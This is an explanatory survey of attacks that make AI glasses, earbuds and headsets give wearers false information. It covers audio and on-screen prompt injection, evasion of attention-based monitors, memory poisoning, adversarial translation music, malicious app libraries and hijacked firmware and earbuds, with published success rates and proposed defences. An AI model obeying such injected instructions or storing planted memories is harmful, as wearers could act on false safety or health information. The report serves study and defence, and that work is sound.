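Simple defences did little. Adding a warning and examples of attacks to the model's instructions lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. When the model reviewed its own answers, it caught 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings. Monitoring the model's internal attention caught 93% of attacks. An attacker who knew about the monitor could reduce that to 69% by making the sound draw less of the model's attention, which lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 points. Only a company with access to the model's internals can use this monitor.

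### From a digital file to a room

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied an attacker who cannot see inside the model and plays a command while the user is speaking. They disguised commands in ten ways, mixed them with users' speech and tested them on 11 models. The attack succeeded 49% of the time on average and 69% against Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable model. The lowest success rate was 27%, against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but that model seems to have resisted partly because it was bad at following speech, since it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when nobody was attacking.

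Of the disguised commands, those carried on ultrasound worked 82% of the time, those in a foreign language 72%, and whispered ones only 6%.

The researchers then played the sounds aloud. At half a metre, average success was 69% with the loudspeaker directly in front of the device and 28% with it at a right angle. At 2 to 5 metres, a foreign-language command worked in 10 of 12 cases on three other models. In another test, 20 volunteers used a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, while the researchers played commands without telling them when. Ultrasonic commands worked about 60% of the time, and few people noticed them. With dialect or foreign speech, people often noticed a voice but did not understand it, and a wearer on a street abroad would have no reason to find such a voice odd.

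These attacks were designed to make the phone perform actions, such as sharing the user's location, rather than give false answers. Liu, Li and colleagues list AI glasses among the devices that still need testing, and no published experiment appears to have measured how often a sound in a room makes glasses or an earpiece tell the wearer something false.

The results probably overstate the risk when a wearer asks an ordinary question. A worn microphone is close to the wearer's mouth, so a stranger's loudspeaker is fainter than the wearer's voice. Google's glasses also aim their microphones at the wearer's voice by default, which reduces sound from other directions. Many assistants wait for a wake phrase, which gives an attacker only a short time to be heard. The finely altered recordings made by Chen, Wang and colleagues would also have to work despite distortion from a loudspeaker and echoes.

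Some features remove these protections. To identify a song or translate a station announcement, the assistant must process outside sound. If the device listens all day, an attacker does not need to time the sound to a short listening period.

One defence separates overlapping voices and blocks a second voice that seems to be giving a command. Liu, Li and colleagues found that it reduced the success of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%. It also blocked harmless requests in 14% of tests with cafeteria noise and 35% with meeting-room noise, both settings where people would use an earpiece. A personal device might raise fewer false alarms if it learned its owner's voice, but an attacker could still get through with a good imitation of that voice.

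### Answers built on false sources

An attacker can plant a falsehood in a source without a loudspeaker or any knowledge of the device. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) cites an earlier experiment, PoisonedRAG, in which five planted texts per question produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. Those texts were already in the collection that the model searched, and the attacker had tuned them to it. On the open web, an attacker also has to get the search engine to choose the planted page over other pages. This is probably easier for an obscure question about a local shop than for one about a major news story.

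#### The NewsGuard audit

The best evidence on spoken answers comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (February 2026) reported in *Risky AI* on tests of ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+. They tested each assistant with 20 false claims about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation, putting each claim in three ways. The "innocent" prompt asked whether the claim was true. The "leading" prompt assumed it was true and asked how or why it had happened. The "malign" prompt asked for a script, such as a radio segment, presenting the claim as fact.

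| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leading | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Malign | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 13 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The counts for each prompt follow from the percentages in NewsGuard's chart, as described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. NewsGuard's own article gives ChatGPT 45% and Gemini 50% on the malign prompts in one paragraph, and the reverse in another. The chart has ChatGPT at 50% and Gemini at 45%, which is the only version that fits the totals of 13 and 14.

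Most of the failures were responses to requests to write a false broadcast. They show how somebody could use a voice assistant to produce disinformation for other people, but a wearer looking for information would not make such a request. The innocent prompts are closer to a wearer's questions, and on those ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated one of 20 false claims. With so few questions, that result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. The leading prompts are also realistic, since someone who has half-heard a rumour may well ask why the rumoured event happened.

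The assistants repeated foreign disinformation most often. Across all three kinds of prompt, Gemini repeated it 6 of 15 times and ChatGPT 5 of 15, while Gemini repeated false health claims 1 of 15 times and ChatGPT never did. One of the false foreign stories claimed that a raid in Colombia had uncovered Ukrainian soldiers and weapons among a drug cartel. It came from a Russian influence operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1516.

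#### Propaganda sites and ordinary news errors

Chatbots have cited Russian propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions, Euronews reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). However, a chatbot may cite a page in order to refute it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. An assistant that gives quick spoken summaries of search results may resemble those summaries more than a full chatbot, but neither test covered glasses or earpieces.

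Assistants also distort accurate reporting when no propagandist is involved. In a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and led by the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Gemini had the highest rate, 76%, mainly because of poor sourcing.

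The 45% figure, often quoted on its own, includes missing and misleading attributions, which affected 31% of answers. The share of answers with major accuracy problems, 20%, is a better guide to how often a listener would get false information. That figure describes the assistants of 2025, and their makers have since replaced many of the models. More people now rely on such answers, with 10% of respondents to a 2026 survey using chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

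#### Good sources, wrong answers

In October 2024, before Amazon launched Alexa+, the British charity Full Fact asked Alexa about claims that fact checkers had debunked. Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) reports, for example, that Alexa cited the Australian Associated Press for the claim that the US Food and Drug Administration had said there was no evidence that the mpox virus exists. The news agency's article had explained that the claim was false.

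Amazon said its system had taken the statements out of context from pages that repeat a false claim to debunk it. It said this had happened a very small number of times and that it had fixed the errors. Alexa correctly named a reliable source but read out the claim without the source's verdict that it was false, so the error occurred without anyone planting false information.

Amazon attributes Alexa+'s better results partly to good sources. Leila Rouhi, an Amazon vice president, told NewsGuard that Alexa+ draws on partners including the Associated Press, Reuters, *The New York Times* and more than 200 local newspapers. She also mentioned safeguards throughout the product and continual testing. NewsGuard credits access to accurate news in the subheading of its article, but acknowledges further down that the companies disclose too little to explain the differences.

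The audit can't show that licensing caused the difference in results. Developers can train a model to refuse to write a fake radio segment, whatever news it has access to. NewsGuard also did not count declining to answer as repeating the claim, so an assistant could get a perfect score through caution alone. On innocent questions, where sources should matter most, Alexa+ beat the others by only one answer. Licensing was also not new, since Amazon already listed licensed content providers among the older Alexa's sources in 2024.

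Licensed news is still a sensible protection against invented news stories, since an assistant that checks Reuters first is less likely to rely on a propaganda site. It helps much less with everyday questions. A newspaper is unlikely to list the ingredients in a packet of biscuits or a pharmacy's opening hours, so the assistant has to look elsewhere.

### What a listener cannot see

A spoken answer has no links, which show the names of sources that people use to judge an answer even if they don't click. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that found a connection between trust in AI answers and the news brands they cite. Being unable to click through may matter less, because only one in four ChatGPT users say they do so, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

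An assistant could read its source's name aloud. When Alexa did so in 2024, it made false claims more convincing by attributing them to a fact checker. A reader of the fact checker's page would have seen the claim and the verdict together. A listener also can't see quotation marks, or a web address that imitates a real newspaper's with one letter changed.

Small words are also easy to miss in speech. If a passing bus drowns out the "not" in "this is not suitable for people with nut allergies", the wearer hears the opposite of what the assistant said. The wearer can ask the assistant to repeat the answer, but only after noticing that something is wrong. Repetition would fix a misheard word, but if the source was false, the assistant would probably repeat the falsehood.

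### Live translation

Suppose a traveller wearing translation earbuds asks a pharmacist how often to take a medicine. The pharmacist says "twice a day", but the earbuds translate this as "four times a day". The traveller does not understand the original and the pharmacist does not hear the translation, so neither can catch the mistake. In a longer conversation, one of them might notice a reply that did not fit, but the traveller may just say "thank you" after hearing the dose.

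An outsider can cause a false translation by altering the sound that reaches the system. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this on Meta's Seamless models and a model called Canary, with full knowledge of how the models worked. They first altered recorded speech to make the model output a sentence of their choice. For translation into English by the large Seamless model, the strongest alteration succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts and the weakest in 32.

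A listener would probably notice that the most heavily altered recordings sounded bad, although the researchers describe the alterations as imperceptible. On a standard speech-quality scale that runs from about 1 to 4.5, the researchers measured those recordings at only 1.1 to 1.2 and the most lightly altered ones at about 2.3 to 2.4. A listener who noticed the poor quality would still probably not know what the attacker was trying to do.

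Their second method used background music, which someone in a café would have little reason to suspect. The models mistakenly output sentences even when the input is ordinary music with no words, and Liu, Wu and colleagues generated music that steered this error towards a chosen sentence. This worked for 9 of 10 target sentences in English and 6 of 10 in Italian when they supplied the music as a file. They then prepared music to withstand distortion, played it through ordinary speakers and recorded it with a microphone and a smartphone. About half of these attempts succeeded.

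The target sentences were mostly short outbursts such as "Are you insane?" Inserting one into a conversation could start a quarrel, but it would also make people suspect the translator. Changing "twice" to "four times" in an otherwise correct translation would be far harder to detect. The experiment did not attempt this, and it did not test commercial translation earbuds. No published study appears to have measured what wearers do after hearing a deliberately altered translation.

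For now, a traveller has more reason to worry about ordinary mistakes than about attacks. The prototype camera earbuds got roughly one translation in six wrong without any attack, although they were translating printed text, not speech. Asking the pharmacist to write the number down would guard against both.

### False entries in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now store facts about their users in memory, and some wearables collect these facts from conversations throughout the day. A false entry in this memory can affect an assistant's answers for months, whereas a single false answer usually does harm only once.

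Bee is a small device worn on the wrist or clipped to clothing. Amazon bought its maker in 2025. In *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You*, Al-Sibai describes the month that journalist Victoria Song spent wearing an early version. Bee could not reliably tell speakers apart, and treated speech from television, songs and strangers as information about Song's life. After a bus ride, it recorded that Song, who is not a doctor, had a patient in Louisiana who might harm somebody. It later suggested that she follow up with the patient. Every evening the app prompted Song to confirm or deny its inferences. Bee's chief executive said the company was working on a way to recognise broadcasts.

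Mistakes like these have more serious consequences when a device can act on them. Amazon says Bee can now draft emails and create calendar invitations from what people say. Bee keeps transcripts and summaries but no audio. This protects the people it records, but a wearer who doubts an entry cannot play back the conversation to check who said what.

#### How a stored falsehood becomes an answer

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process in two steps. When an assistant with memory M processes some input U, it may write new entries:

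M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later conversation with new input U′, it retrieves the entries that seem relevant and uses them in its answer:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

W is the part of the system that writes memories, R retrieves them and G produces the answer. Suppose a television character says, "I grew out of my nut allergy years ago," and the device attributes this to the wearer, so W stores a false entry. Weeks later the wearer asks whether a packet of biscuits is safe. R finds the entry because it mentions nuts, and G leaves out the warning, although nothing about the packet or the question looks suspicious.

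Pulipaka and colleagues tested a deliberate version with 700 combinations of documents and false memories. Each document contained hidden instructions to store something untrue about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drink. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory up to 99.8% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, storing only 15 false memories in the 200 tests that aimed to influence later actions. When a separate program managed the memory, the false memory was stored and then altered a conversation in 41% to 74% of tests, depending on the model.

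#### Why filters miss plain falsehoods

An attacker can make an assistant give wrong answers without using hidden instructions. Karunanidhi added ordinary false statements to an assistant's stored conversations, such as that the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory, but the share of questions that the assistant answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A filter designed to block malicious content had caught 83% of hidden instructions in other tests. It stopped none of the 360 false statements, because a filter that examines only the text cannot check facts such as how many playlists somebody has.

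Karunanidhi, whose own product was under test, also tried giving preference to entries from trusted channels. The system ranks each entry by a score of roughly the form

score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust in the channel

With the original settings, the trust term could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The attacker had phrased the false statements like the likely questions, which gave them a similarity lead of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. Giving trust more weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in one test where most of the untrusted material was harmless. But when the true answers had also arrived through an untrusted channel, the system ignored them too, and accuracy fell to 4%.

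This last result is a serious problem for a listening device. Such a device is useful mostly because it hears what other people say, including a doctor's instructions or a colleague's change of plan, and all of those people are untrusted channels in this sense. A rule strict enough to block false speech from a television would probably block the doctor's instructions too.

A long history of ordinary conversation in an assistant's memory offers some protection, because the assistant is less likely to retrieve a false entry when there are many others. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compares five memory systems and finds that planted entries had less effect when the memory already held such a history, but they still influenced later tasks in four of the five systems.

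All of these experiments used text. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in audio assistants, notes that researchers have rarely tested memory attacks on such systems and that the effects of confusing one speaker with another are poorly understood. No one appears to have measured how often a false statement spoken near a wearable ends up in its memory and then in an answer. Song's month with Bee shows that false entries can arise by accident, but it is one person's experience with an early product.

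*Voice Agents* (2026), another survey, argues that an assistant should have separate rules for writing to memory and keep a record of each change. A wearer could then see that the entry about nuts dated from an evening in front of the television. The record would be of limited use if the device had named the wearer as the speaker, as Bee tended to do.

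## Malicious apps, compromised software and hacked devices

A filter for suspicious signs or a record of memory entries is only as trustworthy as the software that runs it. An attacker with code in an app, on the phone or on the glasses can change the question before it reaches the AI model, or the answer before it reaches the user, without altering the model itself. On a device without a display, an attacker can deliver false information just by controlling the speaker at the right moment.

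Researchers have used malicious code inside headset apps to produce false answers and labels. They have also taken control of earbuds and run their own software on glasses. That access to earbuds and glasses might let an attacker give the wearer false answers, but no published test seems to have done this.

### A malicious library in an honest app

The software attacks that Zhang and colleagues demonstrate in *Evil Vizier* hide malicious code in a third-party library. A developer building a shopping assistant for a headset with Unity, a popular game engine, might download such a library from Unity's store or package manager, or from the code-sharing site GitHub, to recognise objects or display 3D models. The library works as advertised, so the developer does not know about the hidden code.

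The hidden code can use only what the app leaves public. This includes the virtual scene, any text field the developer has not closed off, and events, which are messages one part of a program broadcasts, for example when the user makes a gesture, so that other parts can react. Each of the three software attacks below uses one of these.

A malicious library could reach everyone who installs an app that contains it, while a sign put up by an attacker reaches only the people who walk past it. The attacker would first have to get the library into a popular app, and Zhang and colleagues did not test how hard that is. They wrote the malicious code themselves and report no attempt to get it past an app store's checks or a suspicious developer.

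### A second answer on Meta Quest 3

QuestCameraKit is a set of sample projects that shows developers how to connect a Quest 3 headset's cameras to an AI model. The user makes a hand gesture and asks a question aloud. The app waits about a second for the hand to move out of view, takes a picture and sends it to GPT-4o with the question. It then reads the answer aloud.

The gesture triggers a public event, so the hidden library can detect when the user starts asking a question. It then sends the model its own question, timed so that the false answer plays over the real one. The user hears a reply in the usual voice and has little reason to suspect that it answers a different question.

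In one test, the user asked how to get to the door, which was on the left, and the headset directed the user to the right. In other tests, a user who wanted a description of the view heard a long story or an account of OpenAI's safety filters. When the hidden question was a request for a dangerous movement, GPT-4o refused, but the user still got the refusal instead of the description. OpenAI's safeguards blocked openly dangerous advice but not the wrong direction, because GPT-4o had no information that somebody would follow it.

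A recorded message would probably have worked as well, because the attack relies on playing sound at the right time. Using a model lets the attacker fit the false answer to whatever the user is looking at. A more capable model would not protect the user, since the model is correctly answering the question it received. A developer could make this attack harder by numbering each question and playing only the answer with the same number.

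### False prices and missing allergy information in XR-Objects

XR-Objects, a Google research prototype for Android, identifies products in view and attaches a menu to each one, showing details such as its name, price and calories, without waiting for a question. When detection software finds a product, the app crops it from a screenshot, sends the image to Gemini 2.0 Flash with a fixed instruction, and displays the model's response in the menu.

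The screenshot is vulnerable because it contains virtual content as well as the camera's view. Zhang and colleagues wrote a library that draws faint text over the whole screen. If some of the text falls on the product, the model treats it as an instruction. This is also prompt injection, but the text is on a virtual layer instead of a wall.

The library made the app show a price of $9,999 for a drink. It also replaced a product's name, set its calorie count to 50 and removed all its details. In two other examples, the false text made the app hide allergy information and present food as fresh even if it had expired.

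A shopper would not believe a price of 9,999 dollars but would not suspect a drink priced 20% too high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a drinks company might use such an attack to make a rival's product look expensive or fattening. The hidden allergy warning is the most dangerous case, because the wearer sees what looks like an ordinary menu.

These are single demonstrations without success rates. Zhang and colleagues describe the planted text as visually subtle but did not test whether users notice it. They acknowledge that their study leaves human factors largely unexplored.

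### Altered code on Microsoft HoloLens 2

The third attack targets LLMR, a Microsoft system that creates virtual objects from a spoken or typed description. Several language models work in sequence. One plans the task, another chooses the skills it needs, and a third describes the existing scene. A model called the Builder then writes the code, and another called the Inspector helps fix mistakes using error messages from the compiler, the program that turns code into a working app.

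Before the request reaches the Builder, it sits in a public text field. The malicious library adds a sentence there. In the demonstrations, the user asked for a sphere, and the effect depended on the added sentence:

- The user got a cube in place of the sphere.
- A larger cube covered the sphere and blocked the view.
- An invisible object stopped the user from interacting with whatever was behind it.
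- The new code deleted every other object in the scene.
- The code generated fake user input, as if the user had touched the sphere.
- The code printed the user's location or readings from the headset's motion sensors.

The last of these is a privacy attack. The deletion is more relevant to false information, because it would also remove a virtual label warning of a hazard. Fake input could undermine any safeguard that requires the wearer to confirm an action, since the code might be able to press the confirm button itself.

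All the attacks got past the Inspector, which is not very surprising because it is designed to fix code that will not compile, and the malicious code compiled.

#### GPT-5 as a second checker

Zhang and colleagues next asked GPT-5 to look for attacks in 14 malicious instructions and in the code that resulted from each. Their prompt named five kinds of attack to watch for. GPT-5 detected 4 of the 14 cases from the instructions and 4 from the code. It detected two cases both ways, so it caught 6 of the 14, or 43%. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 67%. The study doesn't report how often GPT-5 flags harmless code, which a developer would need to know before using such a checker.

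GPT-5 did particularly badly with instructions that altered an object's behaviour or leaked data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too little headset code. Another likely reason is that the code test did not include the user's request. Code that makes a cube is suspicious only if the user asked for a sphere. A checker could compare the code with the request, but it would have to take the request directly from the user's speech, because the library has already altered the text field.

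Models newer than GPT-5, which came out in 2025, may detect more of these attacks, but they would still need the user's original request to judge whether a harmless-looking cube is part of an attack.

### Advice for app developers

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping events and triggers private, so that a library cannot detect when a question begins. This directly addresses the Quest 3 attack, and closing the text field would do the same for the attack on LLMR. But in many programming languages, "private" is a rule for organizing code, and code running in the same process can be written to get around it. Zhang and colleagues' threat model assumes the attacker does not do this.

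They also recommend sending the model a raw camera picture, or masking and marking any virtual text in a screenshot. This would have stopped the faint text in XR-Objects. An app that needs the virtual content, for instance to answer a question about a virtual object, could compare the screenshot with the camera's view to find what software had added.

Another recommendation is to keep the system prompt secret and add defensive instructions to it. Zhang and colleagues found it harder to write effective attacks for QuestCameraKit, whose system prompt was private, than for XR-Objects, whose prompt was public. The two apps also used models from different companies and faced different types of attack, so the comparison is weak evidence that secrecy helped.

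Finally, they advise developers to use the strongest model available. GPT-4o on Quest 3 told the user to take metal objects out of a microwave, which the assistant on Ray-Ban Meta had failed to do, but both missed the mobile phone among the dirty dishes. A stronger model helps most with ordinary errors and crude instructions, but it doesn't help when the attacker plays another answer over the correct one.

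### Unapproved software on Ray-Ban Meta glasses

All three software attacks used headsets or phones. Most AI glasses have been less open to outside code, but this is changing. Meta's Device Access Toolkit now lets developers write phone apps that work with its glasses. The Meta AI app on the phone downloads a small companion app and installs it on the glasses to handle the connection.

In *Hacking the meta ray-ban smartglasses*, the vulnerability researcher pamoutaf (2026) replaced the companion app on a borrowed pair of the glasses with her own version. She did not want to take the glasses apart, so she studied their software by obtaining a copy of an official update. Up to firmware version 126, the glasses did not check that the companion app came from Meta, so she could get them to install her version by interfering with the Meta AI app on the phone.

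Ray-Ban Meta glasses have no screen, so pamoutaf made them beep to show which part of her code was running. For example, three beeps meant the code had started, and six meant something had gone wrong. Later she opened a connection that let her send commands from the phone.

The beeps show that unapproved code could use the speaker. A similar app could presumably play recorded speech, but her app gave no spoken answers. It ran only when a developer's app on the phone opened a session with the glasses, and it had only the permissions of an ordinary app. She was still looking for a way to gain wider permissions when she lost access after about five days.

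#### A signature check with an off switch

Firmware 127 added a check of the app's digital signature. To create a signature, a company calculates a short fingerprint of a file and processes it with a secret key. The device has a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If anyone changes the file, its fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches.

Arntz (2026), in *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*, explains why this was not enough. The glasses took the setting that turned the check on or off from a file supplied by the phone. They confirmed that this file had the correct format but not that it was free of tampering, and pamoutaf turned the check off by changing a single byte. The rule for installing an app was in effect:

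install if c = 0 or V(k, m, s) = 1

Here m is the app, s is its signature and k is Meta's public key. V is 1 if the signature is valid, and c is the setting, with 0 meaning off. Even if the mathematics behind V were sound, the glasses would install any app if an attacker could set c to 0. A safer design would require Meta's signature on the settings file too, or provide no way to turn the check off.

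#### What an attacker would need

As Arntz points out, the person running the code in this case controls the phone. A stranger on the street could not carry out the attack. An abusive partner who set up the victim's phone might be able to, as might an employer who issues both the phone and the glasses. But anyone with that much control could probably interfere with the assistant's answers on the phone itself, since the answers pass through it to reach the glasses.

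Code running on the glasses would matter more if it stayed there when the glasses changed hands. Somebody could pair the glasses with their own phone, install an app and then sell them or give them away. Nobody has shown that this works. An app like pamoutaf's might do nothing after the handover, because the new owner's phone would have to open a session to start it.

Arntz suggests that malicious software could send camera footage to an attacker, but notes that pamoutaf did not demonstrate this. Arntz advises owners to keep the glasses and the app up to date and avoid unofficial apps or modifications. List (2026) also covers the work in *Hacking Meta’s Smart Glasses* and relates it to the existing controversy over covert surveillance. Public discussion of hacked glasses has so far been mostly about what they might record, with much less attention to the false information they might give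 wearers.

#### Earlier and cheaper glasses

An earlier flaw in Meta's glasses was potentially more serious. Baz and Guzu told the security conference OffensiveCon how they had used a weakness in the Bluetooth software of Meta's first-generation smart glasses to run their own code remotely. Those glasses took pictures and played sound, but Meta had not yet connected them to a large AI model. The case shows that attackers can compromise glasses without controlling the wearer's phone.

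Arntz describes some cheaper smart glasses as already a security disaster. Buyers have trouble judging this because they can rarely tell from a box or product page whether the glasses verify the origin of their software. Meta pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, and paid pamoutaf. A small brand may have no such programme and may stop issuing updates soon after the sale. Poor security would make it easier to produce false output, but it is not evidence that anyone has done so.

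### Earbuds that accept a stranger's connection

WhisperPair is a group of attacks on headphones, earbuds and speakers that use Google Fast Pair, a system for connecting Bluetooth accessories with one tap. The researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium who discovered the flaw report on their WhisperPair website that an attacker can connect to a vulnerable accessory in a median of 10 seconds. The method worked at up to 14 metres and required no action by the owner or access to the owner's phone.

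Fast Pair requires accessories to ignore a new phone unless the owner has put them in pairing mode. Many products lack this check. According to *Researchers Warn of Eavesdropping Vulnerabilities in Popular "Fast Pair" Bluetooth Devices*, they disconnect from the owner's phone and connect to the attacker's device, even while in use. ChannelNews' *Security Flaw in Bluetooth Headphones Could Let Hackers Listen In* reports at least 17 affected products from 10 brands, including Sony, JBL and Google.

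The KU Leuven researchers confirm that the attack lets an outsider play audio at high volume and record through the microphone. TechSpot adds that an attacker can mute the audio.

Together, these abilities would let an attacker impersonate an assistant. An attacker who heard the wearer ask about a packet of biscuits could answer in a synthetic voice, without accessing the real assistant or its model. The attacker could also mute a spoken warning. No one, including the KU Leuven researchers, seems to have tested whether a wearer would be fooled. Any music or call would stop when the earbuds disconnected from the owner's phone, which might reveal the attack, but a wearer who was not listening to anything would have less to notice.

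In a related attack, if the earbuds have never connected to an Android device, an attacker can register them to their own Google account and track the owner's location. The owner may eventually get a correct warning about unwanted tracking, but it names the owner's own earbuds, so the researchers expect some people to dismiss it as a bug.

#### Why the flaw reached so many products

An accessory without the pairing check works normally for its owner, so ordinary testing does not reveal the omission. The affected products had passed both their makers' quality tests and Google's certification. The researchers propose building the check into the calculation of the encryption key, so that pairing depends mathematically on the owner's intention. A maker that left out this step would probably find that its earbuds could not pair at all, and would fix them before sale.

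KU Leuven reported the flaw in August 2025, and Google rated it critical and paid the maximum reward of $15,000. Google has said its Pixel Buds have the fix, according to ChannelNews. Owners of other earbuds need an update from the manufacturer. Because the flaw is in the earbuds, updating the phone does not help, and iPhone users are affected too. A factory reset does not remove the flaw, and owners cannot turn off Fast Pair in the earbuds. Many people never update their earbuds or do not know that they can.

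### Which safeguards would stop which attacks

Phones and headsets rely on three standard protections. Code signing lets a device reject software that the device maker has not approved. Isolation keeps each app's memory and data separate from other apps. Permissions control which sensors and data an app may use. The table shows how these protections apply to the attacks above.

| Attack | Signed software | Isolation between apps | Restricted permissions |
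|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer on Quest 3 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| False labels in XR-Objects | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Altered code on HoloLens 2 | No effect | No effect | Could block access to location and sensor data |
| Unapproved app on Ray-Ban Meta | Stops it, if an attacker cannot turn the check off | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Hijacked earbuds | Does not stop the connection | No effect | No effect |

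The protections do little against a malicious library because the developer signs the finished app with the library inside, which makes the signature valid. A signature proves who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the code is harmless.

Hijacked earbuds are a separate problem, because the attacker connects to them as a phone would, without installing anything. Signing firmware still helps, because it prevents attackers from passing off malicious firmware as the update that fixes the flaw.

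#### Isolation between apps and inside them

If the malicious code had arrived as a separate app, isolation between apps would have made the three software attacks much harder. On the Quest 2, for example, each VR app uses a shared service that runs in a separate process. According to Meta (2023), a small broker program connects the app to the service, and the two then communicate directly. A flaw in the shared service could let one app affect others.

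The engine would need to isolate each library from the rest of the app. Web browsers already do this with some advertisements, which run in a frame that cannot read or alter the surrounding page. A headset engine could give each library its own part of the scene and let the app control which events the library receives. The Quest 3 library then could not detect when a question had begun, the XR-Objects library could not draw over a product, and the HoloLens library could not edit the user's request.

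This would be inconvenient for developers, who would have to decide what each library may do. A library that recognises objects needs the camera picture, for example, and one that places labels needs to draw in the scene. Some developers would probably grant everything to get the app working. A library that legitimately supplies product labels could still supply false ones.

#### What permissions leave out

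Permissions apply to the whole app, so a malicious library gets every permission its host app has. An assistant needs the camera, the microphone and an internet connection to work, and these were enough for the Quest 3 attack. Tech Times UK's *Smart Glasses Could Be Watching You Back* (2026) reports that when the technology site Cybernews compared seven brands of AI glasses, Meta's phone app asked for the most permissions, 70. The count is a rough guide at best, since microphone access can matter more than dozens of minor permissions.

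Phone makers designed permissions mainly to protect personal data, so permissions control what an app can learn about the user much more closely than what it can tell the user. On Android, for instance, an app needs the user's permission to record sound but not to play it. That is reasonable for a game, because users don't mistake its sounds for advice. But in a pair of glasses, the assistant's voice and any other app's voice come from the same speaker, so the wearer cannot tell which one is talking. A device could reserve a particular voice or opening tone for its own assistant and block other apps from using it, though this would not help if the attacker controlled the earbuds themselves.

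## Virtual objects and labels that misrepresent the surroundings

In the attack on XR-Objects, the malicious library changed the price of a drink in a floating menu. A wearer knows that software drew such a menu. But a mixed-reality headset can also draw a cardboard box on the floor or a logo on a shirt that looks real. The wearer may then be wrong about what is physically there without asking a question or hearing an answer.

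Researchers have tried misleading virtual content on people who did not know they were taking part in a test of attacks. It changed what most of them did, but many knew it was virtual.

### Why people take virtual objects for real

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, explains the effect through distal attribution, the process by which the brain treats a sensation as belonging to something in the outside world. When a hiker puts a walking stick down and it sinks, the hiker feels this in the hand but perceives soft mud one step ahead and adjusts their stride. The brain could in principle have concluded that the stick had gone soft.

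The brain does this by adding the sensation to a mental model of the surroundings, and it sometimes gets the model wrong. In a car wash, Rosenberg often feels the parked car moving when only the rollers outside are, because the brain has far more experience of moving cars. A virtual object can cause a similar mistake. If a virtual table behaves as a table should, the brain may add it to the model along with the real furniture.

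Experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in the early 1990s suggested four conditions for this:

- Real and virtual objects keep their correct positions relative to each other in three dimensions.
- The person can interact naturally with both.
- Real and virtual objects affect each other in believable ways.
- Sight, sound, touch and the sense of where one's body is all agree in time.

A delay of only 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could stop people from accepting a virtual object as real. Fine visual detail matters less. Furniture in a dark room seems real even when it is barely visible, but a table would stop seeming real if somebody's leg passed through it. A virtual book that sinks into a real desk seems unreal for the same reason, however detailed it is.

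Rosenberg argues that Apple Vision Pro and Meta Quest 3 have brought convincing mixed reality to consumers. Both headsets use cameras and depth sensors to map the room, then show the wearer live video of it with virtual objects added. People can confuse virtual objects with real ones even without an attacker. *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 20% of people in virtual reality sat on a virtual chair without checking that a real one was there, and another in which people mistook about 20% of virtual objects for real ones when asked later.

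Captions in ordinary smart glasses, by contrast, appear to the wearer as notes on top of the scene and not as part of it. Rosenberg compares them to a film projected on a wall, which may show people in a room but does not make viewers believe that the room continues behind the wall. The wearer will not mistake a caption for a physical object but can still believe the words. Someone with a nut allergy who reads a false "nut-free" caption beside a packet of biscuits may eat them, even knowing that the glasses supplied the text.

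### Classifying false virtual content

Two research groups have classified these attacks. In *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) of Duke University first classify them by what the attacker changes, which may be a single character, a word or phrase, or a pattern. They use "pattern" to mean anything visual that conveys meaning without words, such as a colour, a symbol or an arrow.

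They then compare the information in the physical scene, T<sub>r</sub>, with the information in the wearer's view, T<sub>a</sub>. An attack can have three effects:

| Effect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces information | T<sub>a</sub> has as many items as T<sub>r</sub>, but at least one has a different meaning | A mirror-image 3 laid over the real one turns "Exit 3" into "Exit 8" |
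| Obscures information | T<sub>a</sub> ⊂ T<sub>r</sub> (something is missing) | A virtual box covers the line that lists hazelnuts |
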